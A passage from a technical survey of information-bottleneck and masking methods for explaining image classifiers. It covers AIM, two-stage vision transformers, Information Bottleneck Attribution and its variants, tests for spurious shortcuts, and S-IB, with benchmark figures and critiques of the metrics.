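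An area penalty also does not account for how much detail a region contains, so limiting the area does not limit the number of bits. Each open position passes all its channels at full precision, with no noise, and its features may already describe most of the image. In principle, a mask that is 25% open could let through everything the classifier needs from the other 75%.

An area target transfers between networks more easily than a value of β, but a single target has to work for objects of different sizes.

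### Birds on the wrong background

Alshami and colleagues tested AIM on datasets made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds. Either 100% or 95% of the birds in the training pictures have the matching background, while the test pictures contain all four combinations of bird and background. The usual score is accuracy on the worst of the four. In TravelingBirds, each of 200 species has its own kind of scene in training and a random one in testing.

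The localisation score is the energy pointing game (EPG), the share of a Grad-CAM map's total that falls inside the object's outline. The table compares plain ConvNeXt-tiny with the two-mask version of AIM at both area targets.

| Dataset | Accuracy: plain | AIM 25% | AIM 35% | EPG: plain | AIM 25% | AIM 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds 100%, worst group | 39.6 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 68.5 |
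| Waterbirds 95%, worst group | 81.6 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 71.7 |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5 | 77.4 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 85.0 | 77.7 |
| CUB-200 | 87.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 68.3 | 75.2 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet100 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

Accuracy rose a lot on images with misleading backgrounds and hardly fell on the ordinary photographs of CUB-200 and ImageNet100. The gains depend on the network, though. With the older ResNet-101 and a 25% target, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds 100% rose only from 36.5% to 38.1%.

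Localisation was less consistent. With three masks and a 35% target, EPG was lower than the plain network's on five of the study's six datasets and equal on the sixth. On Waterbirds 95%, this version raised worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to 90.7%, but EPG fell from 68.3 to 63.0. The classifier relied less on the background even though its Grad-CAM maps covered more of it.

In a separate series of runs on Waterbirds 95%, raising the area target from 10% to 40% with three masks cut EPG from 84.3 to 41.7, but worst-group accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 90.7%. Accuracy therefore gives little guidance in choosing the target, and someone who wants well-placed maps would need outlines to tune the target, as with InfoMask.

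Without an area penalty, the three-mask version still reached about 89% on the worst group, even with about 71% of the mask area open. Much of the gain may therefore come from the top-down pathway and its extra losses rather than from hiding the background. No ablation keeps the pathway but removes the masks, so the two effects can't be separated.

EPG also scores the AIM network's Grad-CAM maps, not its masks. In a user study, 107 people likewise compared Grad-CAM maps, not masks, from the two networks and preferred AIM's in 70.7% of 2,675 choices. They were asked which map focused better on the main object, so their answers measure localisation.

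CUB-200 birds tend to be near the middle of the picture, so a mask could do well just by selecting the centre. To test for this, the researchers cropped the pictures so that the birds were off-centre and often partly cut off. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 10 points for both networks, but AIM stayed about 2 points ahead, and in the example pictures its masks shifted to the edge with the birds.

### Masking from the bottom up

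In an appendix, Alshami and colleagues test the more obvious design, in which masks sit between the blocks of the main network and each block receives only what the previous mask let through. This would reduce leakage, because a position masked early could not contribute to later features. Earlier networks of this kind added the unmasked features back in after each block, but Alshami and colleagues leave out this shortcut so that masked positions stay empty.

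The more blocks they masked, the worse the classifier did on CUB-200:

| Blocks masked | 25% target | 35% target |
|---|---|---|
| Last three | 72.8% | 67.5% |
| Last two | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| Last one | 86.2% | 87.0% |

The unmasked network reached 86.8% accuracy in this experiment, and the top-down version reached about 88.7%. With three masked blocks, accuracy varied by more than 8 points between runs. The early masks stayed almost fully open despite the area penalty, and only the mask on the last block narrowed to the bird.

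The researchers suggest that early layers need information from the whole picture before the network can tell what matters. That is plausible, but the size of the penalty suggests that training also failed. On Waterbirds 95%, all three masks stayed 100% open when the target was 25%. With the weight of 6 the researchers used throughout, each open mask adds about 3.4 to the loss, or about 10 for all three. Guessing between two classes gives a cross-entropy of only 0.69, so a network that closed three-quarters of each mask at random and guessed would have had a much lower loss than the trained one. The experiment therefore shows that this procedure could not train early masks, but a better procedure might.

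### Hiding patches from a second network

Even a perfect mask lets background information through if it is applied after the network computes its features. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) compared this late masking with early masking, which removes the background before the features are computed. Both used masks from a segmentation model trained on annotated images. On CUB-200 birds moved to new backgrounds, early masking gave 88.8% accuracy and late masking 74.8%. On the original backgrounds, the two were less than a percentage point apart.

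The same team's two-stage vision transformer, discussed earlier for its hard and soft masks, applies early masking without marked outlines. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, tokens exchange information through attention. The first stage processes all the patches and assigns each one to a part or to the background by comparing its features with learned prototypes for a set number of parts. The second stage is another transformer whose attention is restricted to the patches assigned to a part.

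This stops information from leaking through receptive fields. The visible tokens can't attend to background patches, so no second-stage layer, however deep, can mix in pixels from those patches. Pixels outside the mask can influence the prediction only by affecting which patches the first stage selects.

Both stages train together, and each has a classification loss. Other losses shape the parts, for example by favouring background at the edges of the image. The team turned off this edge loss for chest X-rays, where disease can appear near the edge.

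On ordinary pictures from CUB-200, the two-stage model was slightly less accurate than a single fine-tuned transformer of the same type, scoring between 90.1% and 90.6%, depending on the number of parts, compared with 91.6%. On the moved birds, the two-stage model scored about 86% and the single fine-tuned transformer scored 68.4%. The single transformer scored 76.6% on the moved birds when its pretrained weights stayed frozen, which suggests that fine-tuning had made it rely on backgrounds. The second stage adds an estimated 30% to the computation if the mask keeps 30% of the patches.

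The two-stage model reached 97.0% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds. This is higher than AIM's figures, but it is little evidence about the masks, because the two-stage model starts from DINOv2, a transformer with far stronger pretraining. Fine-tuning DINOv2 alone beat all the earlier robustness methods in the comparison on both Waterbirds and the cat-and-dog pictures. On a test that swaps the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, the two-stage model's accuracy was only 2.4 points lower when the new background came from a random class instead of the right one. This was the smallest drop of any model tested, including larger ones.

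With more parts, the overlap (intersection over union) between the selected patches and the true outlines of moved birds rose from 63.7% to 70.2%, but accuracy stayed at about 86%. As with AIM, localisation and classification did not improve together.

### What the choice of patches can still reveal

The first stage processes the whole image and has its own classification loss, so it may already have classified the image when it selects patches. The second stage receives the patches' positions along with their content, so the first stage could still encode the label in the positions it selects.

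Masking is harder for convolutional networks because they need a value at every pixel, and the grey or black used to fill masked regions is unlike anything in their training images. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) proposes layer masking, which reduces the effect of this filling.

Tests with changed backgrounds can reveal some codes but not others. If the first stage selected a wide region for birds on water and a narrow one for birds on land, moving the birds would break the code, and accuracy would fall. The good results on moved birds make such a code unlikely. But the first stage could also recognise the species from the bird itself and signal it through the shape of the mask, and changing the background would not break that code.

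The ablations offer some indirect evidence. Accuracy on the moved birds was 76.0% without a second stage, 83.7% with a frozen second stage, which had little chance to learn a code, and 86.1% with the full model. Most of the benefit therefore does not depend on the second stage adapting to the masks, although the classification layer on top must still learn the labels and could learn a simple code.

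Using a single part and removing the losses that shape the parts had a larger effect. Accuracy fell to 80.2% on the moved birds and from 88.6% to 79.1% on the worst group of cats and dogs. Without these losses, the first stage can select any patches that help the classifier, as in the joint-training methods that Jethani and colleagues criticise. The drop may mean that the masks encoded something about the background, or just that they included more of it. A test like EVAL-X could help distinguish these explanations.

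### Removing a misleading part

When a mask visibly includes background, a person can see the problem and correct it, which is harder with a hidden code. On the cat-and-dog pictures, a model with eight parts used one of them for indoor furnishings, probably because cats were more often indoors in the training set. Removing that part raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%, while removing any other part had no effect or made the result worse. But a model with four parts reached 88.6% without any correction, so the number of parts mattered more than the correction.

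The team made a similar correction on X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many patients with this condition already have a drainage tube, and a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. In the group where this shortcut hurt most, late masking gave an AUC of 48.1%, about the same as guessing, and the two-stage model gave 65.9%. One of that model's parts covered the centre of the chest, where collapsed lungs rarely show but tubes often do. Removing it raised the worst group's AUC to 67.3% but lowered the average over all patients from 92.1% to 90.6%.

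The team also tried dropping patches whose features lay unusually far from every part's prototype, which doesn't require judging individual parts. Together, the two corrections brought the worst group's AUC to 69.0%, compared with 72.0% for a model trained with boxes around the disease. Using their test data, the team could measure the worst group's score with each part left out in turn. Choosing which part to remove would be harder for a hospital that did not know which of its X-rays contained tubes, because it would have to judge from the maps alone.

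## Information Bottleneck Attribution, a bottleneck added after training

Masks built in during training only explain classifiers that were trained with them. Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), from Schulz and colleagues, explains an already trained classifier without changing its weights. A mask replaces part of one layer's activations with noise, and the saliency map shows how much information still passes through at each location.

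### Replacing activations with matched noise

Let R be the feature map at the chosen layer. Schulz and colleagues used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and put the bottleneck roughly in the middle of each. For a standard 224 × 224 picture, both layers have 28 × 28 positions and 512 channels, or 401,408 activations. Each activation has its own λ between 0 and 1, and the next layer receives

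Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

The noise ε comes from a Gaussian with the feature's mean and variance across images. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains.

The later layers were trained on activations in a certain range, and adding noise on top of R would push values outside it. Setting activations to zero can also mislead the classifier. If a feature averages 5 and rarely falls below 3, a zero is itself a strong signal. Replacing an activation completely with matched noise avoids both problems.

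The match is less exact when λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5 for every image, Z has half the variance of R, because the signal and the noise each contribute a quarter of R's variance. Schulz and colleagues also point out that λ and R both depend on the image, so the mean of Z can shift too.

### The penalty for each activation

To work out the penalty, first standardise the activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Call the result r. For a given image, the standardised Z is then Gaussian with mean λr and standard deviation 1 − λ. A standard Gaussian again stands in for the true distribution of Z, so the earlier formula, ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), applies. Substituting μ = λr and σ = 1 − λ gives the penalty for one activation:

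−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1)/2 nats.

| Activation | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (average) | 0 | 0.32 | 1.81 |
| r = 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 2.21 |
| r = 3 (very unusual) | 0 | 1.44 | 5.45 |

The penalty is zero when only noise passes and grows without limit as λ approaches 1. Unusual activations incur a larger penalty than average ones, but even an average activation incurs some, because passing it transmits the information that the value was average.

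The saliency map is the sum of the penalties over the 512 channels at each position, enlarged from a 28 × 28 grid to the size of the picture. In one example from Schulz and colleagues, monkeys' faces receive up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree in the same picture receives almost none. Schulz and colleagues consider it an advantage to measure in bits per pixel, because this allows comparisons between images and between networks.

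The total penalty is much larger than the information the classifier needs. At the recommended setting on ResNet-50, the penalty averaged 0.098 per activation, or about 39,000 over the whole feature map. Choosing one of the 1,000 labels in ImageNet, the photograph collection used here, takes at most 10 bits. Part of the excess comes from treating correlated activations as independent when summing. The rest is unavoidable because the classifier is frozen. It cannot use a compact code for the label and needs the evidence in its usual form, spread over many activations.

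Schulz and colleagues also report an initial average of 2.5, which is lower than the formula allows. Every λ starts at about 0.993, where the formula gives at least 4.5 nats for any activation and about 5 on average. If they used a different scale throughout, comparisons within their study still hold, but the absolute numbers are less reliable.

### Fitting a mask or predicting one

The loss is again the classifier's cross-entropy plus β times the total penalty. Schulz and colleagues recommend β = 10/k, where k is the number of activations, so the second term equals ten times the average penalty per activation.

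The main version, the Per-Sample Bottleneck, fits a new mask to each image. It starts with almost no noise, so the classifier works normally at first. Each step makes ten copies of the image, adds different noise to each, and adjusts the mask to lower the average loss. The mask is finished after ten steps, which run the image through the classifier 100 times in total. Each step also blurs the mask slightly to prevent a grid pattern, which would otherwise form because some layers skip part of their input. Maps of the same image can differ a little between runs because the noise is random.

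The other version, the Readout Bottleneck, trains a small network to predict the mask. The classifier first processes the image without noise, and the readout network combines feature maps from several depths into a value of λ for each activation. The classifier then processes the image again with the noise added. Training the readout network takes many passes through the ImageNet training set, but afterwards it can produce a map for a new image without fitting. Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the per-sample version because it performs better and requires only the mean and variance of each feature.

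### Boxes, missing tiles and random weights

To test localisation, Schulz and colleagues used 11,849 ImageNet images in which the object's bounding box covered less than a third of the image. For a box of n pixels, they measured the share of the map's n highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it.

Their degradation test measures faithfulness by dividing the image into tiles and replacing them one by one with a constant colour. Replacing the highest-scoring tiles first should make the classifier's confidence fall quickly, and replacing the lowest-scoring ones first should make it fall slowly. The test's score is the area between these two confidence curves. The table shows results for 14 × 14 pixel tiles. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the classifier's output score back through the network by its own rules, and the researchers could only run it on VGG-16.

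| Method | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.541 | 0.517 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.576 |
| LRP, better version on boxes | – | 0.441 | – | 0.467 |
| IBA, per-sample | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| IBA, readout | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.536 |

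The per-sample version leads by 0.152 on the box test for both networks. The degradation scores are much closer, and Guided Grad-CAM is slightly ahead on ResNet-50. With 8 × 8 tiles, IBA leads on both networks.

The degradation test also favoured IBA, because Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by searching for the best degradation scores, while the other methods used their inventors' suggested settings. Guided Grad-CAM's high score casts doubt on the test itself, because the method's maps barely change when the network's weights are random. The tuning affects the box test less, but that test measures only localisation.

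IBA passed the weight randomisation test. On 200 images, randomising just the last layer reduced the similarity between the old and new maps by about 0.4, on a scale where identical maps score 1. Maps from guided backpropagation and LRP stayed similar even after much of the network was randomised. The result applies mainly to the per-sample version of IBA, because the researchers did not retrain the readout network for the randomised classifiers.

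### What zero bits guarantees

If the penalty is zero for a region, the classifier received only noise from that part of the feature map and still produced the label. This guarantees that the region is not necessary for the prediction, whereas a low Grad-CAM score does not.

In practice the penalty only comes close to zero, because the function that produces λ never reaches zero. The guarantee applies to positions in the feature map, not to pixels, so information from pixels under a blank part of the map can leak through open positions nearby, as in InfoMask. At the layer used in VGG-16, each position can respond to a square of 60 × 60 pixels, and neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart.

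The more important limit, which Schulz and colleagues acknowledge, is that a region given zero bits may still contribute when there is no noise. Suppose a map for the railway picture highlights the tracks and gives the locomotive zero bits. This shows that the classifier can recognise the scene from the tracks, but without noise it may still rely on the locomotive, or on both. The researchers introduce IBA by pointing out that earlier methods cannot guarantee that the network ignores the locomotive, but IBA can't guarantee this either.

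### A map of what would suffice

The per-sample version needs a target label and fits the mask to make the classifier give that label. This can change the prediction that the method is meant to explain. The table shows the percentage of test images that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the masks in place. Without a bottleneck, it classified 76.0% correctly.

| β | Per-sample | Readout |
|---|---|---|
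| 1/k | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 42.7% | 30.2% |

At the recommended setting, fitting the mask corrected the classifier's prediction on more than a fifth of the images. For these images, the map shows evidence for a label that the classifier did not choose. When the classifier was already right, its probability for the target still usually rose to nearly 1.

Schulz and colleagues interpret this as the removal of negative evidence, meaning evidence for other labels. Suppose a picture shows a dog and a tennis ball, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "tennis ball" 0.2. A mask fitted to "tennis ball" can cover the dog with noise, which raises the probability of "tennis ball" to almost 1. The map correctly shows that the ball is sufficient for that label, but it doesn't explain why the classifier gave "dog" the higher probability.

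The readout network doesn't receive the label when it maps a new image, so it cannot tailor the mask to the answer in this way. Its accuracy falls as β rises, as expected when a classifier loses information. This may also partly explain its lower score on the box test.

*Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) extends IBA to models that match pictures with captions. Its method, M2IB, needs no class labels because it keeps the parts of the picture that predict the caption's features, and vice versa. But if the caption doesn't match the picture, M2IB is still optimized to connect them. In *TIB*, Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) call the results forced explanations. Their method estimates how reliable each pair is and reduces the pressure to fit unreliable ones.

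On pictures with marked objects, TIB's maps overlapped the correct region more than M2IB's did, both for accurate captions (16.3% versus 14.2%) and for deliberately altered ones (11.8% versus 8.7%). Both methods did worse with altered captions, and all four overlaps are low.

A sufficient region can also leave out repeated evidence. This matters for chest X-rays, where a doctor wants to see every sign of disease. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore reversed the task in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*. Their method, Inverse IBA, searches for the smallest region whose replacement with noise makes the classifier stop predicting the label. If two areas show the same sign, the region has to include both.

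In one X-ray, IBA highlighted only two of the lung regions with the highest severity score, 3, while Inverse IBA highlighted every region with that score and one with a score of 1. On a set of COVID-19 X-rays, Inverse IBA overlapped the marked regions better than IBA for all three severity classes tested. On the NIH X-rays, which cover eight kinds of finding, its average overlap was lower, at 0.088 compared with IBA's 0.114.

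Removing all the evidence for a disease should leave the classifier uncertain, but the reversed objective keeps rewarding lower probabilities for the label, down to zero. It can therefore favour noise that misleads the classifier over noise that only hides the evidence.

### Noise the classifier did not meet in training

Murphy's objection that post-hoc bottlenecks disturb a network in ways its training did not prepare it for applies to IBA despite the matched noise. IBA matches the noise to each activation separately and draws it independently, but in a real feature map neighbouring positions tend to have similar values and channels tend to vary together. A heavily masked map therefore consists largely of combinations of values that no photograph would produce. The later layers may respond to these combinations arbitrarily, and optimising a mask on one image for ten steps could exploit those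 responses.

The readout results give some support to the noise design. At β = 10/k, the average penalty was only about 3% of its starting value, but ResNet-50 still classified 66% of images correctly. If unfamiliar noise had badly confused the classifier, its accuracy should have fallen much further. However, the readout network learned to place the noise where it did least harm, so the result does not show how the classifier would respond to other arrangements. The per-sample version's 98.4% accuracy is weaker evidence because its masks were made using the label.

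If a new classifier is trained on images with pixels removed, a drop in its accuracy can't be a reaction to unfamiliar images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) used the ROAR test described earlier, which retrains in this way. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell early when the pixels chosen by IBA were removed. With guided backpropagation and two other methods, it did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. IBA had therefore found pixels that carried information about the label.

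However, ROAR tests a new classifier trained on altered pictures, so it shows that the pixels were informative but not whether the original classifier used them. Smooth maps also score better on the test. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the maps from their own method, the method's score rose to the level of the best methods in the comparison.

Matched noise probably disturbs the classifier less than grey tiles or zeros do, but there is no undisturbed alternative to compare it with, because testing what a classifier can do without a region requires changing that region.

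### Choosing a layer, or going back to the pixels

The map also depends on where the bottleneck sits. An early layer has a finer grid, so the map can follow an object's outline. But neighbouring activations in early layers are very similar, so the penalty counts the same information many times. In one example, where the important object was a broom, Zhang and colleagues moved the bottleneck from the middle of VGG-16 to its first layer. As they did, the broom gradually disappeared from the map and the scores spread evenly over the picture.

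Their method, InputIBA, uses a deep layer to find a mask for the pixels. It first runs ordinary IBA at a deep layer. It then trains a generative model to find a noisy version of the picture that produces about the same distribution at that layer. This gives each pixel a preliminary mask value, g. Finally, it fits the mask that becomes the saliency map, with a value m for each pixel and the penalty

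ln((1 − gm)/(1 − m)) + (1 − m)²/(2(1 − gm)²) + r²(m − gm)²/(2(1 − gm)²) − ½.

If g = 0, this is the same as IBA's penalty with m in place of λ. If g = 1, the preliminary mask fully admits the pixel and the penalty is zero for every m below 1, so the penalty pushes the final mask to close only at other pixels. This prevents the broom from disappearing, but it also makes the result depend on the deep layer's map. If that map misses some evidence, the final map is likely to miss it too.

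InputIBA localised better than IBA, scoring 0.476 against 0.356 on a measure that combines many thresholds for what counts as highlighted. Guided backpropagation scored 0.421 on the same measure, which again shows that a method can localise well without being faithful. InputIBA took 24 seconds to produce a single map on a powerful graphics card.

Khakzar and colleagues instead combined the maps from several layers, keeping only the places that every map highlighted. On the NIH X-rays, this raised the average overlap with the radiologists' boxes from 0.114 to 0.189. But because this discards places that only some of the maps highlight, the regions that remain may not be sufficient for the prediction.

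Choosing a layer is harder in transformers, because attention moves information between tokens at every layer. A token late in the network may hold information that came from other tokens. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied IBA to BERT, a language model, and scored the words in its input. They then removed the highest-scoring 11% of tokens and measured how far the target label's probability fell in BERT without the bottleneck.

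| Text | LIME | Integrated gradients | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| Sentence pairs, familiar sources | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| Sentence pairs, new sources | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| News topics | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Sentence pairs, smaller set | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |

LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, and integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. IBA clearly beat both on the film reviews and the first two sets of sentence pairs, but it came last on news topics, where no method caused much of a drop. The bottleneck was after layer 9. In a separate test on film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave better maps than the others, so a layer outside these three would have given weaker results.

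*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found no layer that was reliably best for images. In one example, the map from an early layer highlighted a barrel, while maps from two later layers, explaining the same prediction, highlighted the top and the bottom of some wheels. This is possible if each map shows one of several sufficient sets of evidence, but a person who sees only one map wouldn't know about the other sets.

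Averaging the maps over layers improved the scores only on images that the classifier was confident about, and it required running IBA once per layer. Hong and colleagues' method, CoIBA, adds noise to several layers at once and shares one λ per token across them. A token that matters in any of these layers can then keep its information in all of them. Hong and colleagues claim a stronger guarantee than IBA's, namely that what the mask discards is unnecessary in every layer covered.

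The guarantee still applies to the classifier with noise added, so the original classifier may use the discarded tokens. Adding noise at several layers may even strengthen Murphy's objection, since each layer after the first receives activations disturbed by earlier noise.

### Shortcuts that nobody has thought of

One reason to explain a trained classifier is to find out whether it relies on something it shouldn't, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post-hoc maps can reveal such a shortcut to someone who is not looking for it, but they did not include IBA.

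The researchers trained faulty classifiers on pictures in which one class always had a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When the signal was added to a picture of another class, a faulty classifier changed its answer to the class associated with that signal more than 85% of the time, while a sound classifier did so less than 10% of the time. The task in the table was to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, with a tag as the shortcut. The scores measure how similar two maps look. The researchers consider 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 moderate.

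| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty classifier on tagged X-rays, and the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound classifier on tagged X-rays, and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound classifiers, both on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. All four methods highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the classifier did not, which could lead a person to reject a sound classifier. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

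The third row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues treat high similarity as a sign that people would not notice the fault from the maps. By that standard guided backpropagation clearly fails, while the other three methods produce maps that look quite different for the two classifiers. But a hospital with one classifier has no sound version to compare it with. Even with two maps to compare, a difference does not identify its cause, because two sound classifiers trained from different starting weights might also produce different maps.

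*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect an unknown shortcut and, according to its subtitle, some of them "may be effective".

Some of these problems would affect IBA too. No map can highlight a tag on an X-ray that doesn't have one, so a person would discover the classifier's use of tags only by mapping X-rays that have them. A map also shows where the evidence is but not which property of it matters. If IBA highlighted a blurred background, a person might conclude that the classifier used the objects in it and overlook the blur.

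IBA might produce fewer false alarms, since its penalty favours covering a tag that the classifier doesn't need. But if an image contains both the tag and genuine signs of the class, either could be enough for the classifier, and the mask may keep only the genuine signs. The map would then look reassuring even though the classifier relies on the tag whenever those signs are missing.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. Without any explanation, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 3 for the faulty classifier and 4 for the sound one, whether or not people knew about the shortcuts.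 Only the group that knew about the shortcuts and had results from TCAV rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a classifier depends on a concept a person names in advance.

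## Training a classifier so that post-hoc explainers localise better

Information Bottleneck Attribution takes the classifier as it is, while the built-in masks need a special architecture. A third option is to train an ordinary classifier so that existing explainers produce better maps of it. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (Shu, Meng and Luo, 2025) proposes such a method, S-IB, which adds two terms to the training loss. S-IB doesn't change the classifier's architecture or the explainers, and it doesn't need objects to be marked in the training images.

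### Shaping the gradient

Let X be an image and p the list of probabilities that the classifier predicts for it. S-IB computes the gradient of half the squared norm of p:

R = ∇ₓ ½‖p‖² = Σ pᵢ ∇ₓpᵢ.

R has one value for every input value. It weights each class's gradient by that class's probability, so it needs neither the correct label nor a choice of class. With two classes, let a be the probability of one class and s its score minus the other's. Then

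R = a(1 − a)(2a − 1) ∇ₓs.

The factor in front is zero at a = 0.5, rises to about 0.096 at a = 0.79, and falls to about 0.01 at a = 0.99. Very confident predictions therefore have a small gradient.

Large values of R mark the foreground. The mask has three settings: a pooling window, a quantile and a slope. They suggest that training averages the size of R over a neighbourhood, compares the average with a quantile of the values in the picture, and uses a sigmoid to turn the difference into a mask value M between 0 and 1. Multiplying X and R by M gives the foreground pixels and foreground gradients, and multiplying them by 1 − M gives the background ones. In outline, the loss is

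cross-entropy − w₁ × dependence(foreground R, foreground X) + w₂ × variation,

where w₁ and w₂ are weights.

The dependence term uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares pairs of images. In its default linear form, HSIC is high when images with similar foreground pixels also have similar foreground gradients. The variation term penalises deviations of the background gradient from its average, which pushes it towards a constant.

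Because the mask comes from the classifier's own gradient, "foreground" means the places where the prediction is already most sensitive. If the classifier recognises water birds by the water, the mask may select the water, and training then strengthens the shortcut. The quantile also fixes roughly how much of each picture counts as foreground. At 0.7, for example, about 30% of the picture would count, whether the animal is small or fills the frame.

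### From mutual information to an optimisation bias

The first version of the paper presents S-IB as an information bottleneck and claims that, under mild conditions, R is a minimal sufficient statistic of the image for the label. This would mean that R keeps everything the image reveals about the label and as little else as possible. The first version also describes the two terms as maximising mutual information in the foreground and minimising it in the background.

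The revised paper keeps a weaker, local theorem. Near a given image, the prediction can be recovered from R if the network is linear there up to its final softmax and its matrix of derivatives has high enough rank. In the two-class formula, ∇ₓs is fixed within a region where the network is linear, so R changes only through a. If ∇ₓs is not zero, R determines a as long as a stays on one side of the turning point at 0.79. Values on opposite sides can give the same R, as a = 0.60 and a = 0.94 do.

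The theorem only partly covers the four networks in the experiments. The revised paper gives only a first-order approximation for the vision transformer, which uses a smooth activation function called GELU, and for the three convolutional networks during training, when batch normalisation makes each image's output depend on the other images in its batch. The theorem also leaves out the soft mask, because the mask changes with the image. Recovering the prediction from R is also different from knowing the label, since a wrong prediction has a gradient too.

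The two penalties also differ from mutual information. Linear HSIC detects only linear relationships. If x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and r = x², x determines r and the two share 0.92 bits of information, but their linear HSIC is zero. HSIC can also be too high, because the same mask multiplies both the pixels and the gradients. Where the mask is closed for some images and open for others, both products are zero for the same images, which can make them correlated even if the original pixels and gradients are unrelated.

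For the background, the revised paper bounds the mutual information between the pixels and the gradients after adding Gaussian noise to the gradients. Without the noise there is no such bound, because shrinking the gradients removes no information. The bound leaves out the average that the variation term subtracts, so a background gradient that is constant within each picture but differs between pictures could carry information without any penalty.

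The first version reported mutual information of 0.3 to 0.6 within each region and below 0.01 between foreground and background, and took this to confirm that S-IB separates the two. The revised paper says these numbers are linear HSIC estimates and do not prove independence. It describes S-IB as a bias on optimisation rather than a classical information bottleneck. That description is more accurate, because S-IB doesn't limit the information that reaches the decision, and the trained classifier still receives every pixel at full precision.

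### Higher accuracy and slightly better boxes

Shu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32 on five datasets, with and without S-IB. S-IB raised top-1 accuracy in all 20 pairings of network and dataset, by 0.30 to 2.52 percentage points. The largest gain was for ResNet-50 on the bird photographs of CUB-200, from 75.63% to 78.15%. The same network gained only 0.36 points on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the correct label is among the model's five most probable, fell in five of the 20 pairings, including by almost a point for DenseNet-121 on dog breeds.

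Each figure is a single estimate, and the revised paper does not claim statistical significance across runs. A gain of 0.3 points could easily be chance, but gains in all twenty comparisons are harder to dismiss. They suggest that S-IB at least does not reduce accuracy when it improves the maps.

The localisation tests used six explainers on birds, pets (cats and dogs) and dog breeds. Three use gradients at the input: gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. The other three are CAM methods, which combine a late layer's feature maps: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. With ResNet-50, overlap with the boxes rose by an average of 0.9 points for the CAM methods and 0.03 points for the gradient methods. On the other three networks, the CAM methods gained only 0.3 to 0.6 points on average.

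The first version explains this difference by the CAM methods' more direct use of the gradients that S-IB shapes. A simpler explanation is that the cut-off probably left the gradient saliency maps almost blank, and a blank map cannot show much improvement. On the dog breeds, gradient saliency classified 27.7% of the pixels correctly as object or background, and its overlap score was half that, 13.9%. An empty map would produce these scores if the boxes filled about 72% of each picture and the overlap score averaged the results for object and background. It would get all of the background right and all of the object wrong, so its overlap score would be the average of 27.7% and 0. The ratio between the two scores is nearly the same for the birds and pets.

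Average precision, which uses the ranking of the pixels instead of a single cut-off, rose by about 0.75 points for the gradient methods and 1.4 points for the CAM methods. S-IB seems to have improved both kinds of map a little.

### Insertion and deletion

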